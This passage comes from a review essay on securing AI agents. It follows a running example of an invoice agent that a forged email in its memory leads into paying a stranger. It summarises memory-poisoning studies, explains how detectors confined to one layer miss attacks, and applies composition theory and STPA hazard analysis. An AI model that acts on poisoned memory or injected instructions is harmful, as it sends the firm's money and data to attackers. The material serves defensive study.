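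*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked poisoned content over longer periods of work, in settings that included banking. The researchers planted it once, in a tool result during the first session, and then gave the agent ordinary tasks. Across five memory systems, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15–46% of runs. Tailoring the attack to the memory system raised the range to 30–71%.

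Results also depended on how much the memory already held. After about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the memory system Letta caused no later harm, while another, Memora, still caused it in 45% of runs. The benchmarks from Dash and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues both test attacks across sessions, so they begin to fill the gap that Chu found in earlier benchmarks.

Poisoned content also spread. An agent that acts on it may store a record of its action, and Yang and colleagues suggest that several such records can make a malicious instruction look like established practice. The invoice agent's first wrong payment could enter the archive of past invoices. Someone who later checked the account number against the archive would find that the firm had paid that account before.

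### The experiment that would measure the combination

These studies change what the memory contains, how it works or how the agent uses it. None varies memory integrity and permissions independently. There appears to be no published experiment that does, although the literature is large enough that one may have gone unnoticed. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, cautions that attacks and conditions covered in the same study were not necessarily tested together.

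For such an experiment, researchers would give the same invoices to four versions of the invoice agent, one for each cell of the table above, and count the payments each version misdirected. The interaction is the number of misdirected payments that poisoning adds under full authority, minus the number it adds under second approval. With the invented numbers, this is (10 − 0) − (1 − 0) = 9. Nine of the ten misdirected payments therefore occur only when the memory is poisoned and the agent has full authority.

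Real agents also make ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an invoice, and a second approval would catch some of those. Without the clean-memory versions, the researchers could wrongly credit the approval rule with preventing harm from poisoning when it had only caught misreadings.

Whether poisoned memory and excess privilege interact also depends on whether changes are measured as percentages or counts. If the share of payments that draw on poisoned entries doubled, misdirected payments would double under either rule, from 10 to 20 or from 1 to 2. A researcher who compared only percentage changes would find no interaction. But the firm would lose ten more payments under one rule and one more under the other, so the count is more useful for deciding how much authority to grant.

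*What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) applies this kind of calculation to other features of agents' tasks. In one group of tasks, the interaction between two features was almost 98 percentage points for one controller and zero for another. Interactions can evidently be too large and variable to predict from testing each feature separately.

The closest design to the missing experiment is *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), which pairs a memory of past success using a tool with a strong label in the tool's description. Its main experiment has 900 runs. But it tests a label, which is text the model may disregard, rather than a permission, which other software enforces. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) also uses labels, varying what agents read about each tool's power in tasks that never require a risky tool.

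*Bad Memory* (2026) compares what attackers can achieve through poisoned memory files, including stealing credentials and using tools without authorisation. In ten trials per case, credential theft worked better on weaker models, while unauthorised tool use succeeded often on almost all the models. Because the comparison is between attackers' goals, it doesn't show how much narrower permissions would have helped.

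Security analysts already assume that permissions affect severity. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, that lets other browser extensions trigger some of its tasks. The security firm Manifold Security rates the flaw's severity as high by default, and critical if the user has allowed the assistant to act without asking. This is an expert judgement about a single flaw that doesn't involve memory.

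The firm can mostly work out the effect of a strict limit without the experiment, because an agent that can't pay unconfirmed accounts can't pay the forger. The effect of a softer limit is harder to predict. Clerks may approve payments out of habit or check them against the poisoned memory, and an agent may achieve the same result with a different tool.

Dong and colleagues doubt that permission controls would prevent MINJA, because the attacker uses the same interface as everyone else. But their argument is about getting records into memory. An agent that could open only one patient's file would have trouble returning another patient's prescription, whatever its memory contained. Dong and colleagues did not test narrower permissions.

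## When does checking each part establish that the whole is safe?

Checking each part is enough when the property reviewers check is compositional, meaning the whole has it whenever every part does. "Contains no code that sends email" is compositional, because a system built only from parts without such code has none either. "Cannot by itself send the firm's money to a stranger" is not compositional, because the supplier memory and the payment credential each have that property, yet the invoice agent that uses both can pay £8,400 to a forger. Theorists have studied such failures for decades, and some of their results show how to choose checks on individual parts that together establish a property of the whole.

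### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

The smallest example of the failure has three elements. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes an AI system by its capabilities, which are the things it can do or draw on, such as searching for flights or reading a database. A hyperedge is a rule that a given set of capabilities, held together, produces another one. In Spera's travel example, an agent can book a flight once it has both a price and a visa clearance, but not with either alone.

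The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. Computing it means applying every rule whose requirements the set meets, adding the results to the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. A is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities.

Now take two capabilities, u1 and u2, a forbidden one, f, and the single rule that u1 and u2 together produce f. Then:

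- cl({u1}) = {u1}, which is safe.
- cl({u2}) = {u2}, which is safe.
- cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}, which is unsafe.

For the invoice agent, let u1 be "the memory accepts new bank details from an email", u2 be "the agent can pay any account in the memory", and f be "a stranger can redirect a payment". The data reviewer correctly establishes u1 and the infrastructure reviewer correctly establishes u2, but nobody is responsible for noticing that the two together imply f.

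Parts that are each safe can be unsafe together only if some rule has at least two requirements. If every rule had only one, anything reachable from the combined parts would trace back to a single starting capability, and the reviewer who checked that capability would already have found the danger.

The firm can prevent the failure by banning u1 from every part. No combination of approved parts then contains u1, so the rule can never apply. Spera's conclusion that the failure "cannot be patched by better component design" is therefore too strong. It holds when reviewers ask only whether their own part can reach f, because parts that cannot reach f alone may reach it together. Like any stricter rule for one layer, the ban inconveniences honest suppliers, and someone has to look at the whole system once to learn that the firm needs it.

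### How much the theorem adds

Spera concedes that the phenomenon was already known. Logicians had seen it in systems of if-then rules, and security engineers have studied for decades how attackers combine privileges. In a companion paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog*, Spera (2026) restates the theorem with one rule of the form "p1 and p2 imply q" and notes that any system with such rules behaves the same way.

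The theorem also concerns sets of capabilities, whatever the reason for dividing them. The two requirements can belong to two layers, two agents or two tools in one layer. The theorem fits the invoice agent's confusion of yen with pounds and the forged email equally well. So the result counts against every method that checks parts separately, and gives no special reason to distrust layers.

The theorem also does not show how often safe sets have an unsafe union. Spera approaches that question with 900 trajectories (records of the steps in a task) from two public benchmarks for tool-using agents. In 42.6% of the trajectories, at least one step needed two or more earlier capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

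Joint requirements are therefore common, at least in these benchmarks, but most are presumably as harmless as needing a price and a visa to book a flight. Spera accepts that the figure does not show that any incident happened. To learn how often joint requirements lead to harm, researchers need to combine real parts, as they have begun to do with agents' skills.

The figure is also somewhat uncertain. A program found the joint requirements in ToolBench. Two people labelled a tenth of the sample by hand and agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't show how well the program's labels matched theirs. Spera planned to repeat the count on two more benchmarks, but the paper lists those results as pending. In the companion paper, Spera attributes the same 42.6% to sessions in a telecom company's system with 12 capabilities, which conflicts with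 the main paper.

Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods. These facts are a reason for caution about the claim that firms need the methods, but they hardly matter for the theorem, which anyone can check by hand.

Some of the paper's harder mathematics is wrong. Spera calls an unsafe set, such as {u1, u2}, minimal if removing any one member makes it safe. A list of these minimal sets would be useful because a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include one of them. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method is known for it.

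Spera's algorithm computes a closure in time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. An analyst can therefore quickly test whether a set of ten capabilities is minimally unsafe, meaning that it reaches something forbidden but no longer does if any one member is removed. The test takes eleven runs, one on the whole set and one with each member left out. Listing every minimal unsafe set, however, can take very long. If a harm needs ten ingredients, and each has two capabilities of its own, either of which can supply it, those 20 capabilities contain 2^10 = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets. With 30 ingredients there are more than a billion.

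According to a second theorem, the gain from adding a capability never grows as a system acquires others. The three-element example contradicts this. Adding u2 to the empty set yields one new capability, while adding it to {u1} yields two, u2 and f. The gain grows because of the same interaction that makes the union unsafe.

The correct part of the complexity analysis shows that a firm that has written down all its rules can check the whole agent with a single closure, using very little computation. But the check will find the theft only if the list includes the rule that u1 and u2 produce f, which someone could have written only after thinking of the theft.

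### Secure systems that leak when joined

In the 1980s, computer scientists found a less obvious version of the problem, in which no explicit rule joins the two parts. They wanted people with and without access to secrets to be able to share a computer. One way to define success is noninterference, which means that deleting the secret inputs from any sequence of inputs never changes what people without access see.

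McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined whether a security property still holds when systems that have it are connected. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes this work and reports that the property can fail to hold. This matters because separate teams usually build the components of a large system and would like to verify them separately too.

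*Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report by a team that included McCullough, works through an example using a version of noninterference for systems whose behaviour is partly unpredictable. This version requires whatever the public users see to be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

System A receives secret messages and also sends secret messages of its own at unpredictable times. At an unspecified point, it publicly announces "stop", and then "odd" or "even" according to the total number of secret messages it has received and sent. A public user who sees "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because A may have sent one extra message that changed the count. System B works the same way, except that it waits for A's "stop" instead of issuing its own, and both systems are secure when used alone.

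When systems A and B are connected, each receives the secret messages the other sends. If A sends B one message and B sends A two, both count three and announce "odd". If one more secret message then reaches A from outside before the stop, A counts four and announces "even", while B still announces "odd". Whenever the two announcements differ, a public user knows that someone outside has sent a secret message.

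A's messages hid its secret inputs only as long as nobody else counted them. This is a mismatch because A's security depends on an assumption about its surroundings that B makes false. A reviewer who examined A alone would have had no reason to write that assumption down.

The remedy was restrictiveness, a stricter local property that requires a secret input to leave the publicly relevant part of a system's state unchanged. A fails because each secret input flips the answer A is about to output. Brackin and colleagues prove that restrictive systems stay restrictive when connected. Roughly, if each machine always responds the same way in public from states that look the same in public, the connected pair does too, because the messages between the machines also look the same.

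For the deterministic machines in the original definition, where the inputs fully determine the outputs, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property. The failure therefore concerns systems that can respond to the same input in several ways. These include most language models in use, because they usually choose their words partly at random.

How the parts are connected also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composition preserves noninterference when there is no feedback, meaning that no output gets back to the system that produced it. They also gave a method of connecting systems with feedback that preserves noninterference. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that a wider family of secrecy properties is generally preserved when systems run side by side or in a chain, but often fails with feedback. An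 agent is a feedback loop because the model's tool calls produce results that the model then reads. The theorem about systems without feedback therefore doesn't apply to agents, though an agent may still be secure for other reasons.

These results concern secrecy, but the forged email is an integrity problem. McLean describes the reverse requirement, that input from less trusted people must not affect what more trusted people receive. For the invoice agent, this means that a stranger's email must not affect where payments go.

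A data reviewer who checked this property would reject the supplier memory immediately, because a stranger's email can change a record that the payment tool treats as the firm's own. If the firm had given the reviewer this question instead of the one it used, the reviewer could have found the theft without looking beyond the data layer. But the property is too strict to apply everywhere, because suppliers' emails have to affect some things, such as how much the firm pays them.

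### When a detector in one layer is blind

Chu uses a different theorem to argue that every layer needs its own defences. It deals with detectors, such as a filter that reads tool results and raises an alarm. Chu calls a defence in one layer pure if its alarm depends only on that layer's data. An attack is localised if its harmful content appears in one layer only and leaves the data in every other layer statistically unchanged. The non-transferability proposition says that a pure defence in one layer cannot detect an attack localised in another:

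P(alarm, given the attack) = P(alarm, given no attack).

The detector reads only its own layer, and the attack doesn't change what appears there, so the detector raises alarms exactly as often as before. This proof is correct, but its conclusion is close to a restatement of its assumptions, so its value depends on how often they hold.

Chu believes that most defences in use read one kind of data. That seems right for a program that only checks the format of tool results, but less so for a monitor that reads an agent's whole transcript, including instructions, retrieved memories and tool results.

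The assumption about attacks is harder to satisfy. In the main text of the survey, Chu requires only that the attacker introduce the harmful content in a single layer, and infers that nothing observable changes in the others, which doesn't follow. If an intruder alters an account number in the supplier memory, the harmful content starts in the data layer alone, but the next payment request contains the new number. A check in the payment tool could compare that number with those used in the last ten payments to that supplier and raise an alarm without reading the memory.

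An attack that left every other layer unchanged could not redirect a payment, because the payment request is in the framework layer. The proposition therefore describes the invoice agent well between 3 March, when the false number enters the memory, and 27 March, when the agent uses it. After that, a detector in another layer can find evidence of the attack, and it can still prevent the loss by holding the payment.

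In an appendix, Chu states the stronger condition and says that the theorem does not cover defences that read several layers or attacks whose content spans several layers. The second exclusion removes most of the attacks at issue here, including Chu's own three attack chains. Chu says that no defence in a single layer observes the whole of any of these chains, but a detector can raise an alarm without observing a whole chain.

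When an attack leaves traces in several layers, each trace may be too weak to act on alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 change to a supplier's bank details is forged for every 200 that are honest, and that three warning signs are each ten times as common in forged changes as in honest ones: an email address the supplier has never used, a change shortly before a large bill is due, and an account at a bank that none of the firm's other suppliers uses. One sign raises the odds of forgery from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20, so about 95% of the alarms it triggered would be false. All three together, if they are independent, raise the odds to 5 to 1. Three reviewers who each see one sign could therefore all be right to let through a change that someone who saw all three signs would be right to stop.

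The proposition's proof requires each layer's data to be separate from every other layer's, but the context window merges them. A filter that reads the window isn't confined to a single layer, so the proposition doesn't apply to it. Even so, without labels that show who wrote what, the filter could read the forger's account number and have no way to tell it from a real one.

The proposition also does not cover conjunctions without an attacker, since they contain nothing for a detector to look for. Chu acknowledges that the theory is incomplete and calls for composition theorems that would let engineers combine proofs about components into a security proof for a whole system of agents.

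### Contracts between parts

Software engineers already have a method of this kind for ordinary programs, called assume-guarantee reasoning. They give each part a contract that states what the part relies on from its surroundings and what it will do as long as it gets that. In a version by the computer scientists Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, as McLean explains it, a part that misbehaves still keeps its contract if its surroundings had already failed to provide what it relies on.

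Local checks are then enough under three conditions. Each part must keep its own contract. Everything a part relies on must follow from the other parts' guarantees, or from something about the outside world that the firm is willing to trust. And the guarantees together must imply that the whole is safe. For the invoice agent, contracts that protect bank details might look like this:

| Part | Relies on | Guarantees |
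|---|---|---|
| Accounts clerk | The phone number in the supplier's signed contract is genuine | Confirms a new account only after the supplier reads out its number on a call to that phone |
| Supplier memory | Nobody but the clerk can mark an account as confirmed | Keeps each confirmed account under the supplier for whom the clerk confirmed it |
| Payment tool | Every confirmed account belongs to the supplier it is stored under | Pays only confirmed accounts, which it looks up itself |
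| Model | Nothing | Nothing about bank details |

The memory and the clerk together guarantee what the payment tool relies on. The clerk relies on the document being signed and the supplier being honest, and the firm accepts both assumptions. If every row holds, a forged email cannot redirect a payment, and each reviewer needs to check only one row.

The original invoice agent fails this exercise. Its payment tool also relies on each stored account belonging to the right supplier, but its memory guarantees only that it stores what was in the latest email. No reviewer could see this combination in the separate layers, but it appears in the contracts as a requirement that nothing meets. This works only if someone writes the requirement down, and Chu's list of each layer's assumptions would be a good place to start.

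Contracts can also fail by being circular. Suppose the clerk approves any payment whose account number matches the memory, and the memory marks an account as confirmed once the clerk has approved a payment to it. A false number that gets in once will then keep passing both checks. The usual fix is to order the promises in time. The clerk confirms every account by phone before the agent starts work, and calls again for each later change, so an entry never depends on its own earlier acceptance.

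The argument also depends on a promise missing from the table, that only the payment tool can use the payment credential. If the firm later installs a skill with its own connection to the bank, all four rows still hold, but the money is exposed again. Spera makes the related point that assume-guarantee reasoning verifies a fixed arrangement of parts, whereas agents keep acquiring new ones. The firm would have to review the contracts every time the agent gained a tool.

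The model comes with no guarantee about bank details because nobody knows how to make one hold. A useful guarantee would be that the model never acts on instructions in an email, but this would have to hold for every email anyone could write. Engineers can sometimes prove such a claim about a short program by reasoning through all its possible inputs, but for a large language model they mostly have to rely on tests. If the model doesn't act on the instructions in any of 10,000 test emails, the firm can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 emails of the same kind, but a forger will try to write a different kind of email.

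It is therefore safer to have ordinary software enforce the important guarantees and leave the model with tasks where mistakes do less harm. In the contracts above, the model chooses only which supplier to pay and how much. It can still misread an amount, or pay a real supplier for a bill that someone else forged, but the money goes to a business the firm knows.

Some duties have to stay in the model, such as judging whether a bill matches what the firm ordered. For these, the firm could use contracts that state how often each part may fail. If three parts each break their guarantees in at most 1% of payments, then at most 3% of payments involve any breach, even if the failures tend to occur together. The 3% limit is reliable only if each part stays within its 1% once the parts are connected and someone is trying to cheat, and testing each part on its own may not show whether it does.

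For every guarantee in the table, a record of a single run can show a breach, such as a payment to an unconfirmed account. Noninterference is different, because telling whether a secret input made a difference requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. McLean points out that the Abadi–Lamport method therefore doesn't apply directly to such secrecy properties. *Hypercontracts* (2021) extends contracts to cover them. In its main example, two components each have a contract about which inputs may influence which outputs, and the method derives the contract that their combination satisfies. In *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, Mantel (2002) found that some secrecy properties survive any composition and that others need limits on how engineers connect the parts.

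### The cost of checking combinations

A firm without contracts or a list of rules could have reviewers check each combination of layers. With n layers, there are 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more.

| Layers | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the invoice agent) | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| 7 (Huang, Chu) | 21 | 35 | 120 |
| 10 (MAESTRO v2) | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
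| 11 (Lin and Zhang) | 55 | 165 | 2,036 |

Reviewing all 120 combinations of two or more layers in a seven-layer model would take one person six weeks, at two hours each. A bank might spend that long on an agent that handles customers' money, but a mid-sized firm probably would not, and it would have to repeat much of the work after every major change. Reviewing only the 21 pairs would take about a week.

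Checking every pair of conditions is not always enough. Suppose the firm tightens its rules so that the clerk must approve every payment. The forger now needs three conditions: the memory accepts bank details from emails, the agent can request payment to any account in the memory, and the clerk approves whatever matches the memory. The theft fails if any one of these is missing. If the memory took no details from emails, it would hold only correct numbers. If the agent could not request payments to new accounts, the false number would have no effect. If the clerk phoned the supplier, the clerk would discover the false number. The three conditions therefore form a minimal unsafe set, and someone who considered only two at a time, assuming the third did not hold, would approve every pair.

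Checking combinations of layers can also take less work than their number suggests. In Spera's model, every subset of a safe set is safe, so if the pooled capabilities of all seven layers cannot reach anything forbidden, no smaller combination can either. One computation can therefore show that all 120 combinations are safe. This shortcut requires a complete list of rules and assumes that adding a capability never makes a system safer. Safeguards violate that assumption, because an agent can be safe with a careful clerk but unsafe without one. An analyst can handle this by listing the absence of a safeguard as a separate condition.

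Contracts also limit how fast the work grows as layers are added. If each layer relies on four things, reviewers have 28 requirements to match with guarantees for seven layers and 40 for ten, so the work grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of doubling with each new one. The work shrinks further if most interactions stay inside layers, as in what Herbert Simon called nearly decomposable systems, because each layer then relies on little from the others.

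## What do systems-safety researchers object to, and what do they do instead?

Systems-safety researchers study accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, power stations and spacecraft. They object to the assumption that every accident starts with a broken part, because an analyst who makes this assumption will check the parts, find that they work, and stop looking. Many of them use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which the analyst starts from the harm and looks for actions that would cause it in some circumstances. An analyst who applies STPA to the invoice agent can describe the false memory entry and the authority to pay in a single sentence. In comparisons with older methods, people using STPA have sometimes found more hazards and sometimes much the same ones.

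### Accidents without a broken part

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with two properties will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. The first property is complex interactions, meaning that parts affect each other in ways the operators did not plan and cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that events follow one another so quickly, and in such a fixed order, that nobody has time to step in. Surprises at a university seldom become disasters because its coupling is loose, even though its interactions are complex. A dam is tightly coupled, but its operators can usually see how one part affects the next. Perrow thought nuclear power stations had both properties, and he used the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as his main example. He also warned that extra safety devices can make a system less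 safe, because they add parts that interact.

The forged-email theft involves a complex interaction, since nobody at the firm planned for a stranger's email to determine where money goes. The coupling is loose before the payment, because anyone at the firm has 24 days after the forged email to phone the supplier. It becomes tight after the payment, when the firm may have only minutes to stop the money. The firm could loosen it by holding the first payment to any new account for two days and telling the supplier through its old contact details, a rule that would work even if nobody had imagined the forged email.

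Perrow's accidents still begin with failures, usually several small ones that combine unexpectedly. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued in the early 2000s that an accident can happen with no failure at all. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a property of the whole system that nobody can judge from a single part. In STAMP, a system is safe as long as its controllers, which can be people, programs or organisations, keep it within certain limits. Each controller acts on what Leveson calls a process model, its representation of whatever it controls. If that model is wrong, a controller that is working perfectly can give a dangerous command.

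One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which disappeared on 3 December 1999. It sent no data during its descent, so investigators could establish only the most probable cause. Sensors in the legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the computer could shut off the engines. When the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up, the jolt probably made a sensor briefly signal touchdown, and the software stored the signal. At 40 metres, when the software began using the sensor data, it read the stored signal and shut off the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

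Engineers knew that unfolding the legs could produce false signals, so the sensors behaved as expected. The software also met its written requirements, which prohibited using the sensors until the lander was near the ground but did not mention the false signals. The loss therefore resulted from a mismatch between the software and the sensors.

A sceptic could answer that the requirements were a defective part. Every part worked only if "part" means the hardware and the code, and "worked" means that each met its specification. Whether the theft is a conjunction or a propagation depends on the same choice of standard. Checking the whole system doesn't guarantee success either. Engineers had tested how the legs unfolded on the complete lander, but the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, and the engineers did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

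### Starting from failed parts

Leveson and her colleagues contrast STPA with two older methods. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the components, write down how each could fail, and trace the effects upwards to the whole system. They usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

An FMEA of the invoice agent might have a row for the supplier memory that lists the failure "holds a wrong account number" and the effect "the firm pays the wrong account". That row would cover much of the theft, and the firm could prevent the loss by protecting the stored account number. But the analyst would have no reason to write a row for the payment tool's ability to pay any account in the memory, because that is what the tool is for. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the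 FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, also note that FMEA users consider only one cause of an effect at a time.

In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works down to its possible causes. "And" gates join conditions that are all necessary, and "or" gates join alternatives. The analyst then extracts the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic events that cause the event at the top. These are much like the minimal unsafe sets in Spera's model, so a fault tree can represent a conjunction. For the theft, an "and" gate would join "the memory holds the forger's account number" and "the agent can pay an unconfirmed account".

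The second condition is a permission the firm granted on purpose. The basic events in a fault tree are normally failures, so an analyst has to decide to include something that is working properly. Thomas argues in the MIT thesis *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that fault tree users overlook causes such as flawed requirements. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) rejects fault trees for a similar reason, and also because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event to put at the bottom. Both criticisms are mainly about what analysts tend to look for. They don't show that a fault tree can't represent the cause once somebody has thought of it.

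### From disasters to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the systems-safety argument to AI. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells one kind of case from another. Kroll and colleagues object to treating good scores, including scores for fairness, safety or alignment, as evidence that a product is safe. The scores describe the model, but harm also depends on the surrounding software, the people who use the product and the incentives of the company that sells it. The researchers consider component tests necessary but not enough.

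The logical step applies directly to AI. The union of Spera's two safe sets is unsafe whether the sets describe valves, people or language models. Kroll and colleagues also cite a fitting AI case, a healthcare model in the United States that helped decide which patients would get extra care. It used the cost of each patient's past care as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. This harm came from a false assumption about what the cost data meant, and could have occurred even if the model predicted costs accurately.

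Their other examples give less support to the claim that every part was working. A badly formatted update to a security program shut down a large share of the world's computers, and a cracked circuit on a space shuttle made its control modules read the same sensors differently. Both look like propagation, because something went wrong first. The main example is Chernobyl, where Kroll and colleagues report that investigators found no specific component failure. But elsewhere they blame haste for the Soviet nuclear industry's neglect of design flaws, and a reactor with a flawed design works as intended only in the sense that it matches the design.

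The argument about organisations depends more on analogy. Kroll and colleagues identify conditions that preceded disasters, such as constant rushing, a reluctance to hear bad news, and a habit of blaming operators, and they see the same conditions throughout the technology industry. But if the conditions are that common, many organisations must have them without suffering a disaster. A list drawn from disasters alone can't show how much each condition raises the risk. AI agents also differ from reactors. A company can often switch off or repair an agent within minutes, which loosens the coupling. But attackers search for harmful combinations in software, which matters less in most industrial accidents.

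### STPA on the invoice agent

Leveson and Thomas turned STAMP into a procedure called STPA. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) summarises its four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who controls what, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out what could cause them. Analysts are meant to repeat these steps as the system changes.

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned refuse to accept. For the invoice agent, the firm could start with two:

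- **L-1:** The firm's money goes to someone it does not owe.
- **L-2:** A supplier stops dealing with the firm because of late payment.

A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. It has to lie within the system's boundary, where the firm has some control. The firm can control its agent, the agent's memory and its clerk, but not forgers or its suppliers' email accounts.

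- **H-1:** The next payment to a supplier is set to go to an account that the supplier does not control. [L-1, L-2]
- **H-2:** A genuine bill is overdue. [L-2]

H-1 begins as soon as the false number enters the memory, before any money moves. Inverting this hazard gives the safety constraint that payments must go only to accounts the supplier controls. So far, the analyst has not mentioned any layer or broken part.

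The second step is to draw a control diagram, in which downward arrows represent control actions and upward arrows represent feedback. The diagram includes a finance manager, who sets the rules for the agent and the clerk. A table can hold the same information.

| Controller | Control action | What it acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Sets the approval limit | Agent and clerk | Monthly accounts |
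| Accounts clerk | Approves or rejects payments above £20,000 | Agent | Payment requests; supplier memory |
| Agent | Updates bank details | Supplier memory | Message that the memory tool has saved the entry |
| Agent | Requests a payment | The firm's bank | Message that the bank has paid |

The last column contains no information about who owns an account. The bank's message confirms that money has left, and the memory tool's message confirms that it saved the number. Only the supplier knows that the number is wrong, and the supplier probably won't contact the firm until the payment is late. An analyst could notice this gap just by filling in the table.

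In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The results for the agent's two actions are as follows.

| | Updating bank details is unsafe when | Requesting a payment is unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not act | The supplier really has changed banks [H-2] | A genuine bill is due [H-2] |
| The agent acts | The new account belongs to someone else [H-1] | The account in memory belongs to someone else [H-1] |
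| The agent acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It has already sent the next payment to the old account [H-2] | Nobody has yet confirmed a new account [H-1] |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Rismani and colleagues divide the full description of an unsafe control action into five parts: the controller, the action, the type of error, the context and the hazard. For the theft, the description is "the agent requests a payment when the account in memory belongs to someone other than the supplier [H-1]". The action uses the agent's authority, and the context is the state of its memory. The poisoned memory and the excess privilege therefore appear together in the third step, before the analyst has assumed an attack.

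The four types of error do not supply the context, however. An analyst could fill the same cell with "the firm has already paid this bill" and stop there. To be more thorough, the analyst could list what the agent needs to know before it pays, which is whether the bill is genuine, whether it is still unpaid, and whether the account belongs to the supplier. These three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, and payment is safe in only one. In four of the other seven, the account is wrong. The analyst can then look for where the agent gets each answer. The archive of past invoices helps with the first two questions. For the third, the agent has only the supplier memory, which contains whatever was in the last email.

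The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about. Three examples for the invoice agent are:

- A forged email puts a false number in the memory. The agent treats the memory as the firm's own record and pays, and the firm hears nothing from the real supplier until the payment is late.
- The payment is for £25,000, and the clerk approves it after checking the number against the poisoned memory.
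- An intruder on the cloud server changes the number directly.

Analysts also look for scenarios in which the controller chooses the right action but something goes wrong in carrying it out. For example, the payment tool could get no reply from the bank, try again and pay twice. If the firm added overpayment to its list of hazards, analysts would also find the confusion of yen with pounds, as a gap in the mailbox tool's feedback. STPA doesn't distinguish failures that cross layers from failures within one, so an analyst can find either kind.

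Each scenario leads to a requirement. The first could lead to "the payment tool must refuse an account until the clerk has confirmed it by phone". The firm can use STPA to discover such requirements, then write them into contracts between the parts.

STPA began as a method for preventing accidents rather than attacks, but the unsafe action is the same whether the wrong number came from a forger or a typing mistake. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* describes a security version built on this idea, in which analysts focus on controlling a system's vulnerabilities instead of avoiding particular threats.

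This worked example is much easier than a real analysis, because anyone who has read about the theft already knows what to look for. It shows that the combination fits naturally into STPA and that a few routine questions lead towards it. Experiments would be needed to measure how often analysts find such combinations in an unfamiliar system.

### What STPA added in studies of AI

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three AI systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning program that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew on published work, interviews and meetings, including eight months of monthly meetings with two researchers who worked on methods like the insulin program's. The main steps of STPA suited all three systems, but the analysts had to adapt them, partly because nobody can fully inspect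 how some models reach their outputs.

The researchers found that STPA helped them detect hazards that build up from separate small problems, include social causes of harm, trace each harm to people who could reduce it, and keep watching for new hazards. They drew these conclusions from reflecting on their own work. No second team used another method for comparison, so the study shows that STPA can be used on AI but not that it reveals more than other methods would.

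In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published scenario about an AI agent inside an AI company, and concluded that it can identify causes that unstructured methods, such as expert workshops, may miss. This is plausible, because STPA's four types of error make people consider actions that come too late or not at all, and a workshop has no equivalent. But Mylius did not run a workshop on the same scenario for comparison.

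Carlucci and colleagues used STPA and two related methods to study how a developer could lose control of AI agents that it uses internally. They based their picture of a typical company on public documents. In a review of published safety frameworks, they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies, including duties assigned to nobody in particular. The STPA analysis highlighted delay, which can make a correct decision useless. They used the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which deals with ordinary variation in how people work, to describe how safeguards could weaken gradually without any single failure.

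Tests of a model alone would probably not show any of these problems, since they concern the organisation around it. Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that real companies have them. A company may well have assigned a duty internally even if a public document names no one responsible for it.

Analysts can also use STPA to examine their own software. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to tools in which a language model assists with hazard analysis. The hazards include unlogged model calls, documents from a single analysis that are wrongly labelled with different model versions, and a tampered system description that steers the results. These hazards come from the tool around the model, so a better model would not remove them.

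None of these studies compares STPA with a layered model such as MAESTRO. They show that analysts can use STPA to describe problems outside the AI model, but a good layered model also has headings for those problems. The closest comparisons come from other industries, where researchers have compared STPA with methods that start from components.

### Comparisons with component methods

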